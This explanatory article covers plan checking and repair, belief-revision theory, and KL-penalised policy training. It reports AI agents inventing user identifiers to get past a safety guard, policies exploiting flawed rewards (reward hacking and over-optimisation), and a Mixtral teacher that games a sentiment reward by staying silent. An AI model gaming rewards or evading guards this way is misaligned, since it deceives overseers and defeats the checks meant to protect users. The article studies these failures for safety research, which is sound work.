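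PDDL3, a version of the language from the mid-2000s, lets the modeler add trajectory constraints, which restrict the states a plan passes through. They include "always", "sometime", "at most once" and "sometime before". The modeler can require that a copy exist sometime before the old data disappear. This rules out Fix A and the late backup, but it still accepts a copy that the executor has since deleted. The modeler can instead mark a constraint as a preference, which works like a soft goal.

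Plans with branches need a model checker, which examines every path that execution could take. It pairs each point in the plan with each state the monitor could be in at that point, and searches for a pair in which the monitor is in the "broken" state. AgentProof, one of the tools that Dantas and colleagues review, checks agent workflow diagrams of up to 5,000 nodes this way in under a second. In a test of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a rule that required a human gate.

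Incremental model checking extends the idea of stored pairs to branching plans. After an edit, the checker explores only the combinations that the edit affects and reuses its earlier results for the rest. Dantas and colleagues suggest using it for agents that plan as they go, by checking each new step as the agent adds it. None of the 38 studies in their review guarantees in advance that such plans are safe. Exhaustive checking also takes a lot of computation when there are many possible continuations. According to the review, existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, whereas software projects can need hundreds.

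### When no plan obeys every rule

Sometimes every plan that reaches the goal breaks a rule. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) considers vehicles that can't reach their destination unless they temporarily break a rule such as "always stay in the right lane". Its planner uses a weighted automaton, a monitor whose transitions carry penalties, to score how unsafe each route is.

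This is minimum-violation planning, and there are several ways to weigh the rules. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* gives each rule a penalty and minimises the total. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) ranks the rules by importance and looks for a plan that satisfies as many of the important ones as possible.

Suppose the penalty is 100 for migrating without a copy and 1 for failing to notify users. If S2 is available, the planner chooses Fix B, which scores 0. If S2 is also full and there is no new server, the planner still has to reach the goal, so it chooses Fix A, which scores 100. A reviewer who would rather have no migration than one without a copy therefore has to make the copy rule strict, because a penalty of any size would still allow Fix A.

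The alternative is to change the rule. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, look for the smallest change to the rule that makes an impossible task possible. In one of their examples, a robot must visit three areas and then return to the start while avoiding the first of them. At high speed the robot can't steer precisely, so it needs a wider margin around the forbidden area. That margin blocks the only way back, so an ordinary planner would report failure.

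Such conflicts can be hard to spot. In another example, one rule requires object 2 to reach location 3 after object 1 does, and another forbids object 1 from being there until object 2 arrives. The rules can both hold if the objects arrive together, but the robot can move only one at a time. Combining the rules with the possible movements gives an automaton with 36 states and 240 transitions, in which no sequence of moves completes the task.

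Kim and colleagues write the task as an automaton whose transitions have conditions, such as "in area 3 and not in area 2". A revision may delete conditions but not add transitions or states, and its distance from the original is the number of conditions it deletes. They prove that finding the closest workable revision is NP-complete even with these restrictions.

They also offer a faster method based on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It labels each blocked move with the conditions that would have to be deleted to allow it, then searches for a route that needs few deletions. At each point it stores only one of the smallest sets of deletions found so far, so it can miss the smallest overall revision. In their example, two routes to the same point each need two deletions, and the method keeps one of them. A later move requires a deletion that the discarded route already included, so the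 method deletes four conditions when three would have been enough. It always finds a workable revision if one exists, and in most of their experiments it found the smallest.

Under the backup rule, the monitor stays in "unprotected" only if the next step is neither a backup nor a migration. The smallest revision deletes "nor a migration", which makes Fix A legal at a distance of one condition. This is alarming because a small edit can defeat a rule's purpose, just as it can a plan's. Kim and colleagues intend their revisions as proposals, so that users can see what the robot can do and then choose. A revised safety rule should likewise go to the person who set the original.

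### Repair loops for language-model agents

Most safety systems for agents based on language models check one action at a time and block it if it breaks a rule. The agent then has to find another way, which may be worse. In a study cited in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, a guard blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions by two open-weight models, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. They often invented user identifiers to get around the guard. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of these figures as very low because they come from one study of one kind of task.

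The survey therefore lists "constraint-satisfying plan repair" as an open problem. It proposes combining the kind of repair Fox's group studied with a checker for temporal rules, so that when a rule is violated, the system plans new steps that obey the rules and still reach the goal. Of the enforcement systems reviewed, only Agent-C did anything similar. It replaced a single forbidden tool call with a permitted one, which raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

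GAVEL (September 2026) repairs whole plans for household robots. A language model writes a plan, and a program simulates it on a graph of the rooms, objects and their states. When a precondition fails, the program makes whatever edit follows directly from the failure and simulates the plan again. For example, if the robot is too far away to pick up a cup, the program inserts a move to the cup. If the cup is in a closed cupboard, it inserts steps to move to the cupboard and open it. The program calls the language model again, with a description of the fault, only when no such edit exists or the edits start to repeat in a cycle.

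Wang and colleagues tested the two kinds of correction separately and together on 100 tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: success | Model calls | Qwen3-8B: success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, unchecked | 21.8% | 1 | 41.2% | 1 |
| Faults go back to the model | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Automatic edits only | 67.7% | 1 | 76.2% | 1 |
| Both (GAVEL) | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

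GAVEL also helped stronger models. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.6 to 99.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6 to 99.4 per cent. These tests were symbolic simulations, so they don't show whether a real arm could reach the cup.

GAVEL's safety rules are narrower than LTL. They require the robot to close any container it has opened and to switch off any dangerous appliance it has switched on. Both requirements have the form **G**(open ⇒ **F** close). When a plan breaks such a rule, the obvious repair is to add the missing closing step. Rules that require one step to come before another would need a similar edit earlier in the plan. In Fix A, a program could insert a backup before the migration, find that S1 is full, and insert a step to mount S2, which gives a version of Fix B.

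GAVEL counts a plan as verified only if it is executable, reaches the goal and follows the safety rules. But when it saves its best attempt so far, it ranks reaching the goal above safety. This would be risky for the database, because Fix A would rank above a plan that leaves the database alone.

Other systems save work by keeping the part of the plan that has already passed. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) replays a model's plan up to the first invalid step, then has the model continue from that state. This works best when the valid part is long. With the open-weight model Gemma 4, it solved 69.2 per cent of puzzles, compared with 54.2 per cent when the model started again after a failure. With GPT-5.4-mini without extra reasoning, starting again was better, at 68.0 per cent against 61.4. *SAGE* (2026) describes a planner that also keeps later sub-goals unchanged and rewrites only the remainder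 of the failed sub-goal. It recovered from failures as often as whole-plan replanning, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the language model.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, comes closest to what the survey calls for. A language model writes a branching plan, and a theorem prover checks it against the rules before the agent acts. If the check fails, the model gets a specific diagnosis and can try again up to eight times. One airline rule, like the backup rule, requires one step before another, but it also requires both steps to involve the same item. Before cancelling a reservation, the agent must have checked *that* reservation and found that none of its flights has been flown. The simple backup monitor doesn't check that both steps involve the same database, so it would accept a backup of the wrong one.

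Soteria also reduces re-checking by dividing plans into standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. Each procedure has a contract that lists the procedure's requirements and guarantees. The prover verifies each procedure once and then relies on its contract. With these procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted number of attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

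Soteria broke none of the written rules across 207 tasks and four language models, whereas the best compliance rate among the other systems was 93 per cent. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0 per cent for the best alternative. It did much worse on long tasks with files and documents, where no model completed more than 18.6 per cent.

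Checking the plan accounted for only a small part of this success. In the airline tests, it reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Some plans never passed in full, and the executor, itself a language model, didn't always follow those that did. Violations fell to zero only when He and colleagues added a monitor that checks every tool call just before it runs. The monitor also compares each result with the tool's contract and stops the agent if the result doesn't match, because a mismatch means the proof about the plan rests on a false assumption.

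The perfect score shows only that the plans satisfied the rules as written. Each set of tasks needed 24 to 41 formulas, which took a few hours to prepare with a language model's help. The researchers corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. Without such checks, translation can be much less accurate. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's planning problems were grammatically correct but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. GPT-4o is an old model, but this type of error is still a concern because a checker cannot detect that a rule is wrong and will pass any plan that satisfies it.

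## Minimal change in theories of belief

Logicians had a general theory of minimal change in beliefs, called belief revision, five years before Kambhampati made minimal change an explicit aim of planning. When someone learns something that contradicts their beliefs, they have to give up some of the old ones. There are usually several ways to restore consistency, and logic alone doesn't determine which to choose.

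The standard theory of belief change, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, while Gärdenfors had worked on the link between belief change and conditional sentences (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### The postulates

AGM's postulates are conditions that any rational revision should meet. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014), in *Compositional Belief Update*, list them in a later version by Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, which has six. In plain words:

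- The revised beliefs include the new information.
- If the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, the believer adds it and gives up nothing.
- The revised beliefs are consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Only the content of the beliefs and the new information matters, not the wording.
- The last two postulates cover two pieces of information that arrive together. Revising by both gives the same result as revising by the first and then adding the second, as long as the second is consistent with the result of the first revision.

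### Being wrong and being out of date

Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in 1991 that no single set of postulates suits every application. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), they reserve "revision" for new information about a world that has stayed the same and use "update" when the world has changed, for example because Joe's salary has gone up by 5 per cent or a robot has moved something.

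Suppose you know that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. Then you learn that the book is on the table. If a friend looked and told you, you can conclude that the magazine isn't there. But if a robot has just put the book on the table, the magazine may have been there all along.

Both answers follow from the same measure of distance. A possible world says of each basic statement, or "letter", whether it is true. The Hamming distance between two worlds is the number of letters on which they differ. Here there are two letters, "the book is on the table" and "the magazine is on the table". Your old beliefs allow two worlds, and the new information also allows two:

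| Old world | Distance to "book only" | Distance to "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Book only | 0 | 1 |
| Magazine only | 2 | 1 |

Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, measures the distance from the old beliefs as a whole. For a set *K* of old worlds, the distance of a new world *w* is

*d*(*K*, *w*) = min *d*(*v*, *w*), over all worlds *v* in *K*,

and the revised beliefs allow only the new worlds with the smallest distance. "Book only" scores 0 and "both" scores 1, so the magazine is not on the table.

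Marianne Winslett's update, from the same year, starts from each old world separately and pools the results. From "book only", the closest new world is "book only". From "magazine only", it is "both". The updated beliefs therefore allow both worlds and leave the magazine open. (Strictly, Winslett compares the sets of changed letters rather than counting them. One change is smaller than another if it flips only some of the same letters.)

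Update violates AGM's second postulate, because the news about the book was consistent with the old beliefs and simply adding it would have ruled out the magazine. Katsuno and Mendelzon replaced that postulate with others, including one that requires updating each possible world separately. Their postulates also imply that revising can remove a contradiction from someone's beliefs but updating can't.

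### The choice of letters

Hamming distance depends on the vocabulary. Suppose you believe that the book and the magazine are both on the table, and then learn that at least one of them is missing. Dalal's method flips one letter, which yields the belief that exactly one is missing, without specifying which. Now suppose the vocabulary has a second letter for the book, "the volume is on the table", and a protected rule that the two letters always agree. Removing the magazine still takes one flip, but removing the book takes two. The method now yields the belief that the magazine is missing, although you have learned nothing new about either object. AGM's rule about wording doesn't prevent this, because it covers only different wordings within one vocabulary.

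Winslett's comparison handles this duplicate. Flipping the magazine's letter and flipping the book's two letters change different letters, so neither counts as smaller. But a different vocabulary can still produce the wrong result. If the magazine's letter is replaced by one meaning "the book and the magazine are both on the table or both off it", the two letters still distinguish all four worlds. When only the magazine is on the table, though, adding the book now flips both letters, while swapping the magazine for the book flips only the book's. Under Winslett's update, the magazine is therefore no longer on the table.

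One reply is that the letters should stand for facts that actions change directly. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes a version of STRIPS that applies an action to these basic facts and then derives the other facts from fixed rules. A robot moves objects, so their locations are basic, while "both on or both off" is derived. This gives the right answer here, but someone has to decide which facts are basic, just as someone has to decide when two plan steps count as the same.

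### "At least one of them"

Minimal change also causes problems when the new information is a disjunction ("this or that"). Suppose neither of two objects is on the table, and a robot is told to put at least one of them there. Winslett's update yields the belief that exactly one is now on the table, because putting both there would change more than necessary, even though the robot may well have done so.

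*Propositional belief base update and minimal change* (Herzig and Rifi, 1999) argues that an update should not turn "or" into "one but not both". *Reasoning About Action and Change* traces the problem to postulate U5, which requires that if you update by one statement and then add another, the result implies everything that follows from updating by both at once.

In the example, suppose "the book is on the table" is added to the result of the robot's order. Under U5, this result is compared with a direct update by "the book is on the table", since that statement already implies "at least one". The direct update leaves the magazine off the table, because nothing suggests that anyone touched it. The result of the vaguer order must therefore also exclude the magazine whenever the book is on the table, which rules out the world with both.

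Some researchers have replaced minimal change with dependence. Their updates discard everything known about the letters that the new information concerns, then add the new information. This handles the robot's order correctly, but it can discard too much. If the book was already known to be on the table, an update by "at least one of them is on the table" discards that fact.

Delgrande and colleagues instead update by each part of a disjunction separately and pool the results. For "the book or the magazine", this still gives exactly one of the two, but for "the book or the magazine or both" it allows all three possibilities. The two instructions are logically equivalent, so this method gives up the principle that wording doesn't matter.

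Herzig and Rifi compared ten update methods and found that most of them broke most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They blame the postulates more than the methods, but consider only two methods satisfactory. Another questionable postulate requires every consistent update to succeed. If you believe that someone is dead, an update by "alive" must succeed, even though no such change may be possible. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, conclude that this kind of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

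### Rott's objection

In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* (2000), Rott denies that the accepted theories embody minimal change at all. He quotes leading researchers, including himself, who present minimal change as their guiding principle, and then shows that the obvious way to make the principle precise doesn't work.

Suppose you believe that the book is off the table and the magazine is on it, and then learn that the book is on the table. One possible revision keeps the belief about the magazine. Another drops it and keeps only the new belief and its consequences. The first seems like the smaller change because it gives up fewer beliefs, but it also adds a belief that the second doesn't, that both objects are on the table. Neither set of changes contains the other, so this comparison doesn't determine which revision is smaller.

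Rott proves that the same is true of any two revisions when the new information contradicts the old beliefs, on the standard assumption that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. By this test every such revision is minimal, even one that discards all the old beliefs. Dalal had already pointed out that the postulates also allow a method that discards all old beliefs whenever there is a conflict.

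Rott also criticises the rule that people should give up their least entrenched beliefs, meaning those they are least reluctant to abandon. Suppose you believe that a shop is shut and that Anna is at work. You are surest that if the shop is open, Anna is at work, less sure that the shop is shut, and least sure that Anna is at work. Then you learn that the shop is open. Under AGM you still believe that Anna is at work, because this follows from your firmest belief and what you just learned. But you give up "Anna isn't at work or the shop is shut", although you were surer of that than of Anna being at work.

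Defenders of AGM as a theory of minimal change can appeal to a proof that every method obeying its postulates picks the closest worlds in some ordering. Rott replies that the postulates don't require this ordering to measure closeness. They even allow a method that forgets all old beliefs when new information contradicts them, since this method fits an ordering in which every world outside the old beliefs is equally far away.

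*Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (Schulte, 2001) defines a change as minimal if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Three postulates describe these changes exactly, but they are weaker than AGM's, so minimality in this sense doesn't account for everything in AGM. Rott argues that the AGM postulates don't make people conservative about their beliefs, but he takes no position on whether people ought to be. In practice, whoever chooses the ordering decides what counts as a small change.

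### One change after another

The postulates describe the result of a single revision, but not which worlds become most plausible if the new beliefs also turn out to be wrong. One obvious suggestion is to change the ordering of worlds as little as possible too. In Craig Boutilier's version, the most plausible worlds that fit the new information move to the front of the ordering, and the others keep their relative order.

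Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl showed in the 1990s that this can go wrong. Suppose you know nothing about Fred, so all worlds are tied. You learn that Fred is a bird, and the bird worlds move to the front. You learn that Fred is red, and the world where he is a red bird moves ahead of the rest. Then you learn that Fred isn't a bird. The worlds where he isn't a bird are still tied, because neither earlier step separated them. You therefore stop believing that Fred is red, although nothing you learned contradicts it.

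The rule can also make people cling to beliefs. In Rott's example, you believe that Barney is either French or Flemish, then learn that he isn't French, and finally that he isn't Flemish. Learning that he isn't French moves the Flemish world to the front but leaves the French world ahead of the world where he is neither. When you then learn that he isn't Flemish, you come to believe that he is French, even though you were told he isn't.

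A stronger rule, lexicographic revision, moves every world that fits the new information ahead of every world that doesn't. It preserves the belief that Fred is red and yields the conclusion that Barney is neither French nor Flemish. In both cases, the larger change to the ordering gives the better answer. Darwiche and Pearl proposed extra postulates for repeated revision, but these may not settle which rule to use. Rodrigues's *On the Iteration of Katsuno and Mendelzon Update* adapts them to repeated updates and presents two families of methods, one based on each rule.

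### How hard revision is

In 1992, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob worked out how hard it is to decide whether a given sentence follows from the revised beliefs. Without a revision, this is ordinary deduction, which is complete for co-NP, the class of questions whose negative answers are easy to check. A single world in which the beliefs are true and the sentence is false shows that the sentence doesn't follow.

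After a revision, that world must also be among the closest, so a program has to rule out every smaller change. According to *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009), Eiter and Gottlob showed that classical approaches to revision are Π₂ᵖ-complete. This class is one level above co-NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly harder.

Dalal's method is probably somewhat easier, because it minimises a single number. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) gives its complexity as Θ₂ᵖ-complete, which means that a logarithmic number of NP queries is enough, as it is for finding the closest timetable. The problem is just as hard even when every formula is a list of clauses with at most two alternatives each, at most one of them positive.

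Other restrictions make Winslett's update easier to compute. *Database Repairs and Analytic Tableaux* summarises Eiter and Gottlob's results. The general problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, but it becomes co-NP-complete if the new information has a fixed maximum length, or if all formulas are Horn, meaning that they consist of simple rules such as "if *a* and *b*, then *c*". With both restrictions, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the beliefs multiplied by the size of the question.

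Long sequences of revisions needn't be harder than single ones. Eiter and Gottlob found in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (1993) that questions about the outcome of a sequence are still Π₂ᵖ-complete, although they become PSPACE-complete if the nested counterfactuals may contain negations. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that a polynomial number of calls to an NP oracle is enough to answer such questions for sequences that mix lexicographic revision with several related operations.

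### From beliefs to plans

In their 1993 report, Nebel and Koehler compared plan modification with belief revision. Both tasks require the smallest change to an old structure that accommodates something new, and requiring the change to be minimal can make either task harder.

An executor may have to correct its beliefs before it can decide how to repair a plan. In the database migration, for example, it may find that S1 is full. If S1 was full all along, the correction is a revision, and the executor should also doubt anything it inferred from S1 having free space, such as that last night's backup of another database succeeded. If a job filled S1 this morning, the correction is an update, and last night's backup is probably fine.

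Plan repair differs from belief revision because a plan has to reach a goal. Revised beliefs only have to be consistent and include the new information, so an acceptable result exists whenever that information doesn't contradict itself. Giving up every old belief, for example, still leaves a consistent, if uninformative, set. A repaired plan has to reach the goal from the new state, and there may be no plan that does. Dropping every step would leave the migration undone.

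Plans also need a different way of handling ties. When several revisions are equally good, Dalal suggests accepting only what those revisions have in common. Suppose the executor could mount either S2 or a third store, S3, and both repairs were equally close to the approved plan. Keeping only the steps the two repairs share would leave the five steps of Fix A, which migrates the data without a backup.

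## Keeping a learned policy close to a reference

Machine learning has a version of minimal change that applies to policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A language model, for example, is a policy whose actions are the next pieces of text. Training makes whatever earns a high reward more probable, and developers often keep the trained policy close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

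They do this because the reward is a proxy for what people want and can omit some of it, just as the migration model left out the reason for the backup. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain that the main purpose is to keep the policy near the behaviour on which the reward was trained, where the reward's errors should still be small.

The usual measure of closeness is KL divergence,

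*D*(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)],

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the reference policy and the sum runs over all possible outputs *y*. The divergence is 0 if the policies are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

### The penalised objective

Developers can subtract the divergence from the reward and train the policy to maximise

*J*(π) = E[*r*] − β *D*(π‖π₀).

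E[*r*] is the policy's average reward, and β says how much reward each nat of divergence has to bring in. The best policy under this objective is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

*r*(*y*) = β log [π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*.

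Putting this into the objective makes π₀ cancel out and leaves

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β *D*(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the solution is the updated belief. An output with a prior probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however high its reward.

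Suppose a company trains an agent to deal with failed migrations. The reference policy imitates the company's administrators, who chose Fix A in 1 per cent of cases. The reward measures only speed and is 1 for Fix A, 0.8 for Fix B and 0.6 for Fix C.

| Policy | Fix A | Fix B | Fix C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 1.2% | 91.3% | 7.5% |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 7.5% | 91.3% | 1.2% |
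| Best policy, β = 0.04 | 62.2% | 37.7% | 0.03% |

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value of β where a program can check the answers, and describes 1 as a strong stress test. The penalty's effect depends on the difference in reward divided by β, and recipes scale their rewards differently, so the table shows how the penalty works but doesn't predict what a particular recipe would do.

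*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calculates when the penalty stops preserving a variety of strategies. If the reference policy uses the highest-reward strategy with probability ν, the best policy uses it with probability at least 1 − ε once

Δ/β ≥ ln [(1 − ν)(1 − ε) / (νε)],

where Δ is its lead in reward over every other strategy. For Fix A to go from 1 to 99 per cent, the right-hand side is 9.2. With β at 0.04, a lead of 0.37 is enough.

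### KL limits and ratio caps

Developers can also set a fixed limit on the divergence. To see what such a limit permits, take an event with probability *p* under the reference policy. Raising its probability to *q* requires a divergence of at least

*q* ln (*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln [(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

Suppose the reference policy wipes a server once in a million runs. A policy that wipes it in half of all runs can have a divergence of only about 6.2 nats from the reference, and one that always wipes it can have a divergence of about 13.8. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so even an extreme increase in a rare behaviour can add few nats.

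A cap on the ratio π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) is much stricter than a limit on KL divergence. If no output may become more than 100 times as probable as before, the policy can wipe the server at most once in 10,000 runs. The cap also keeps the KL divergence below ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would allow the policy to wipe the server in 38 per cent of runs.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) are based on this idea. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. Choosing from the top 1 per cent makes no action more than 100 times as probable as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of following the base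 distribution. This holds even for harms that nobody wrote into the utility function.

The guarantee is useful only if serious mistakes are rare in the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget some failures when writing a reward, but shouldn't forget mistakes they often make. But if administrators skip the backup in one migration out of 50, a cap of 100 allows the agent to skip it every time.

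Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Long tasks are a concern partly because the probability ratios between the policy and the reference multiply. With a cap of 100 on each of three successive choices, a particular sequence can become a million times as probable as under the reference. An agent that carries out plans would therefore need a cap on the whole course of action.

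### Small steps and long distances

Trust-region methods limit how far a policy moves in each update. TRPO, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, caps the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) uses a similar constraint, also measured from the previous policy.

PPO, which Schulman's group published in 2017, replaces the constraint with clipping. It compares the new probability of an action with the probability under the policy that generated the training samples. If ρ is that ratio and *A* says how much better the action did than expected, PPO maximises the average of

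min [ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*],

where the clip function replaces ratios outside the range with the nearest permitted value. When an action did well, raising its ratio above 1 + ε brings no further gain. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates this with the usual ε of 0.2. An action with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 has no effective limit, since its ceiling would be 1.08.

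Neither method limits the total distance from the starting policy. If an action's probability rises by 20 per cent in each round of sampling, it goes from one in a million to one half in 72 rounds. In practice, such a rare action might never be sampled, and training can only reward actions that are. But once an action is sampled regularly, the limit on each step only slows its rise.

Developers sometimes move the reference policy too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty can come to dominate a long training run, so that the policy hardly changes any more. Its recipe therefore replaces the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the trained one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows what this permits in theory. If each stage reaches its optimum, then after *k* stages the policy is

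π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*k* *r*(*y*)/β),

which is the solution for a single stage with β divided by *k*. Ten stages with a β of 0.4 thus end where one stage with 0.04 would. In the experiments, however, moving the reference gave a much higher true reward than lowering β did, so the route to a policy also matters.

### Flawed rewards

The best-known test of KL as a measure of over-optimisation is from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against these, and checked the results with the gold model. Its score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

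*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model.

At a given divergence, the penalty raised the policy's score on the flawed reward but not its gold score. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early, but warn that this result may be sensitive to the settings.

They also found that KL divergences are not directly comparable across methods. Generating 60,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score corresponds to a divergence of only about 10 nats, while reinforcement learning needed far more for a similar improvement. They point out that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

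*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets, and notes that earlier studies rarely examined how much divergence a given set of data can support.

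Kwa and colleagues show that the outcome also depends on how often the reward is extremely wrong. Suppose the reference policy gets a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*². Raising the probability of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.00015 nats. The gain comes from rare outputs that exploit an error in the reward. The policy is no more useful, because it almost always behaves as before.

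This requires "heavy-tailed" errors, in which extreme values aren't very rare. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an output's real quality, the researchers prove that weakening the penalty can make real quality as high as one likes, provided quality has no upper limit. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as one that only records whether a test passed, also rules out this failure.

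### Staying close to an imitation

A reference policy is often itself an imitation of people's behaviour, which adds another source of error. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the imitation but infinitely far from the people being imitated. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitation gives it a small probability because it lacks the evidence to rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitation then has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

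The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives simpler ones more weight. One such explanation is "people act normally until event *E*, then do whatever earns the most reward". If *E* has never happened, this explanation fits the past as well as the true one, so the imitator must give it some weight. A policy can then seek reward after *E* with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, if *E* and the reward have short descriptions. More training data reduces the problem very slowly, because other simple events still haven't happened.

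No real system works exactly like this, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive feeling in the student's replies. Mixtral served as the reference policy and also played the student. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. Starting the silence used most of the policy's nats, and continuing it used few.

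With a limit of 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction but with less success. A language model judge still preferred the original Mixtral's teaching in 85 per cent of comparisons. A 10-nat limit allows a policy to always do something that the reference policy does in only one of 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond this way.

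Longer conversations didn't reduce the effect, even though the same total limit allowed less divergence per token. The researchers therefore recommend looking at total divergence. They also propose a cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible explanation, and asks for help with the remaining probability. In theory, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people it imitates, but nobody yet knows how to compute a practical version.

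### Actions and the states they lead to

The KL penalty usually compares action probabilities in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares this penalty with one based on occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state or state-action pair. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the reward gave too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, stay close to the reference policy in its actions, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

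The table shows the true reward in three simulations, where a higher number (closer to zero) is better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL between states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared between states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
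| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

All the penalties prevented the worst results, but comparing actions brought no real improvement over the reference policy in two of the three simulations. The figures are for the best penalty strength in each case. Laidlaw and colleagues could identify it because they knew the true reward, which a developer normally wouldn't know. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, so the difference matters mainly for agents that act over many steps.

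Chi-squared divergence penalizes outputs that the reference policy rarely produces more heavily than KL does, because it grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one half gives a KL divergence of 6.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves, using chi-squared divergence and the correlation between the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy.

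### Closeness and forgetting

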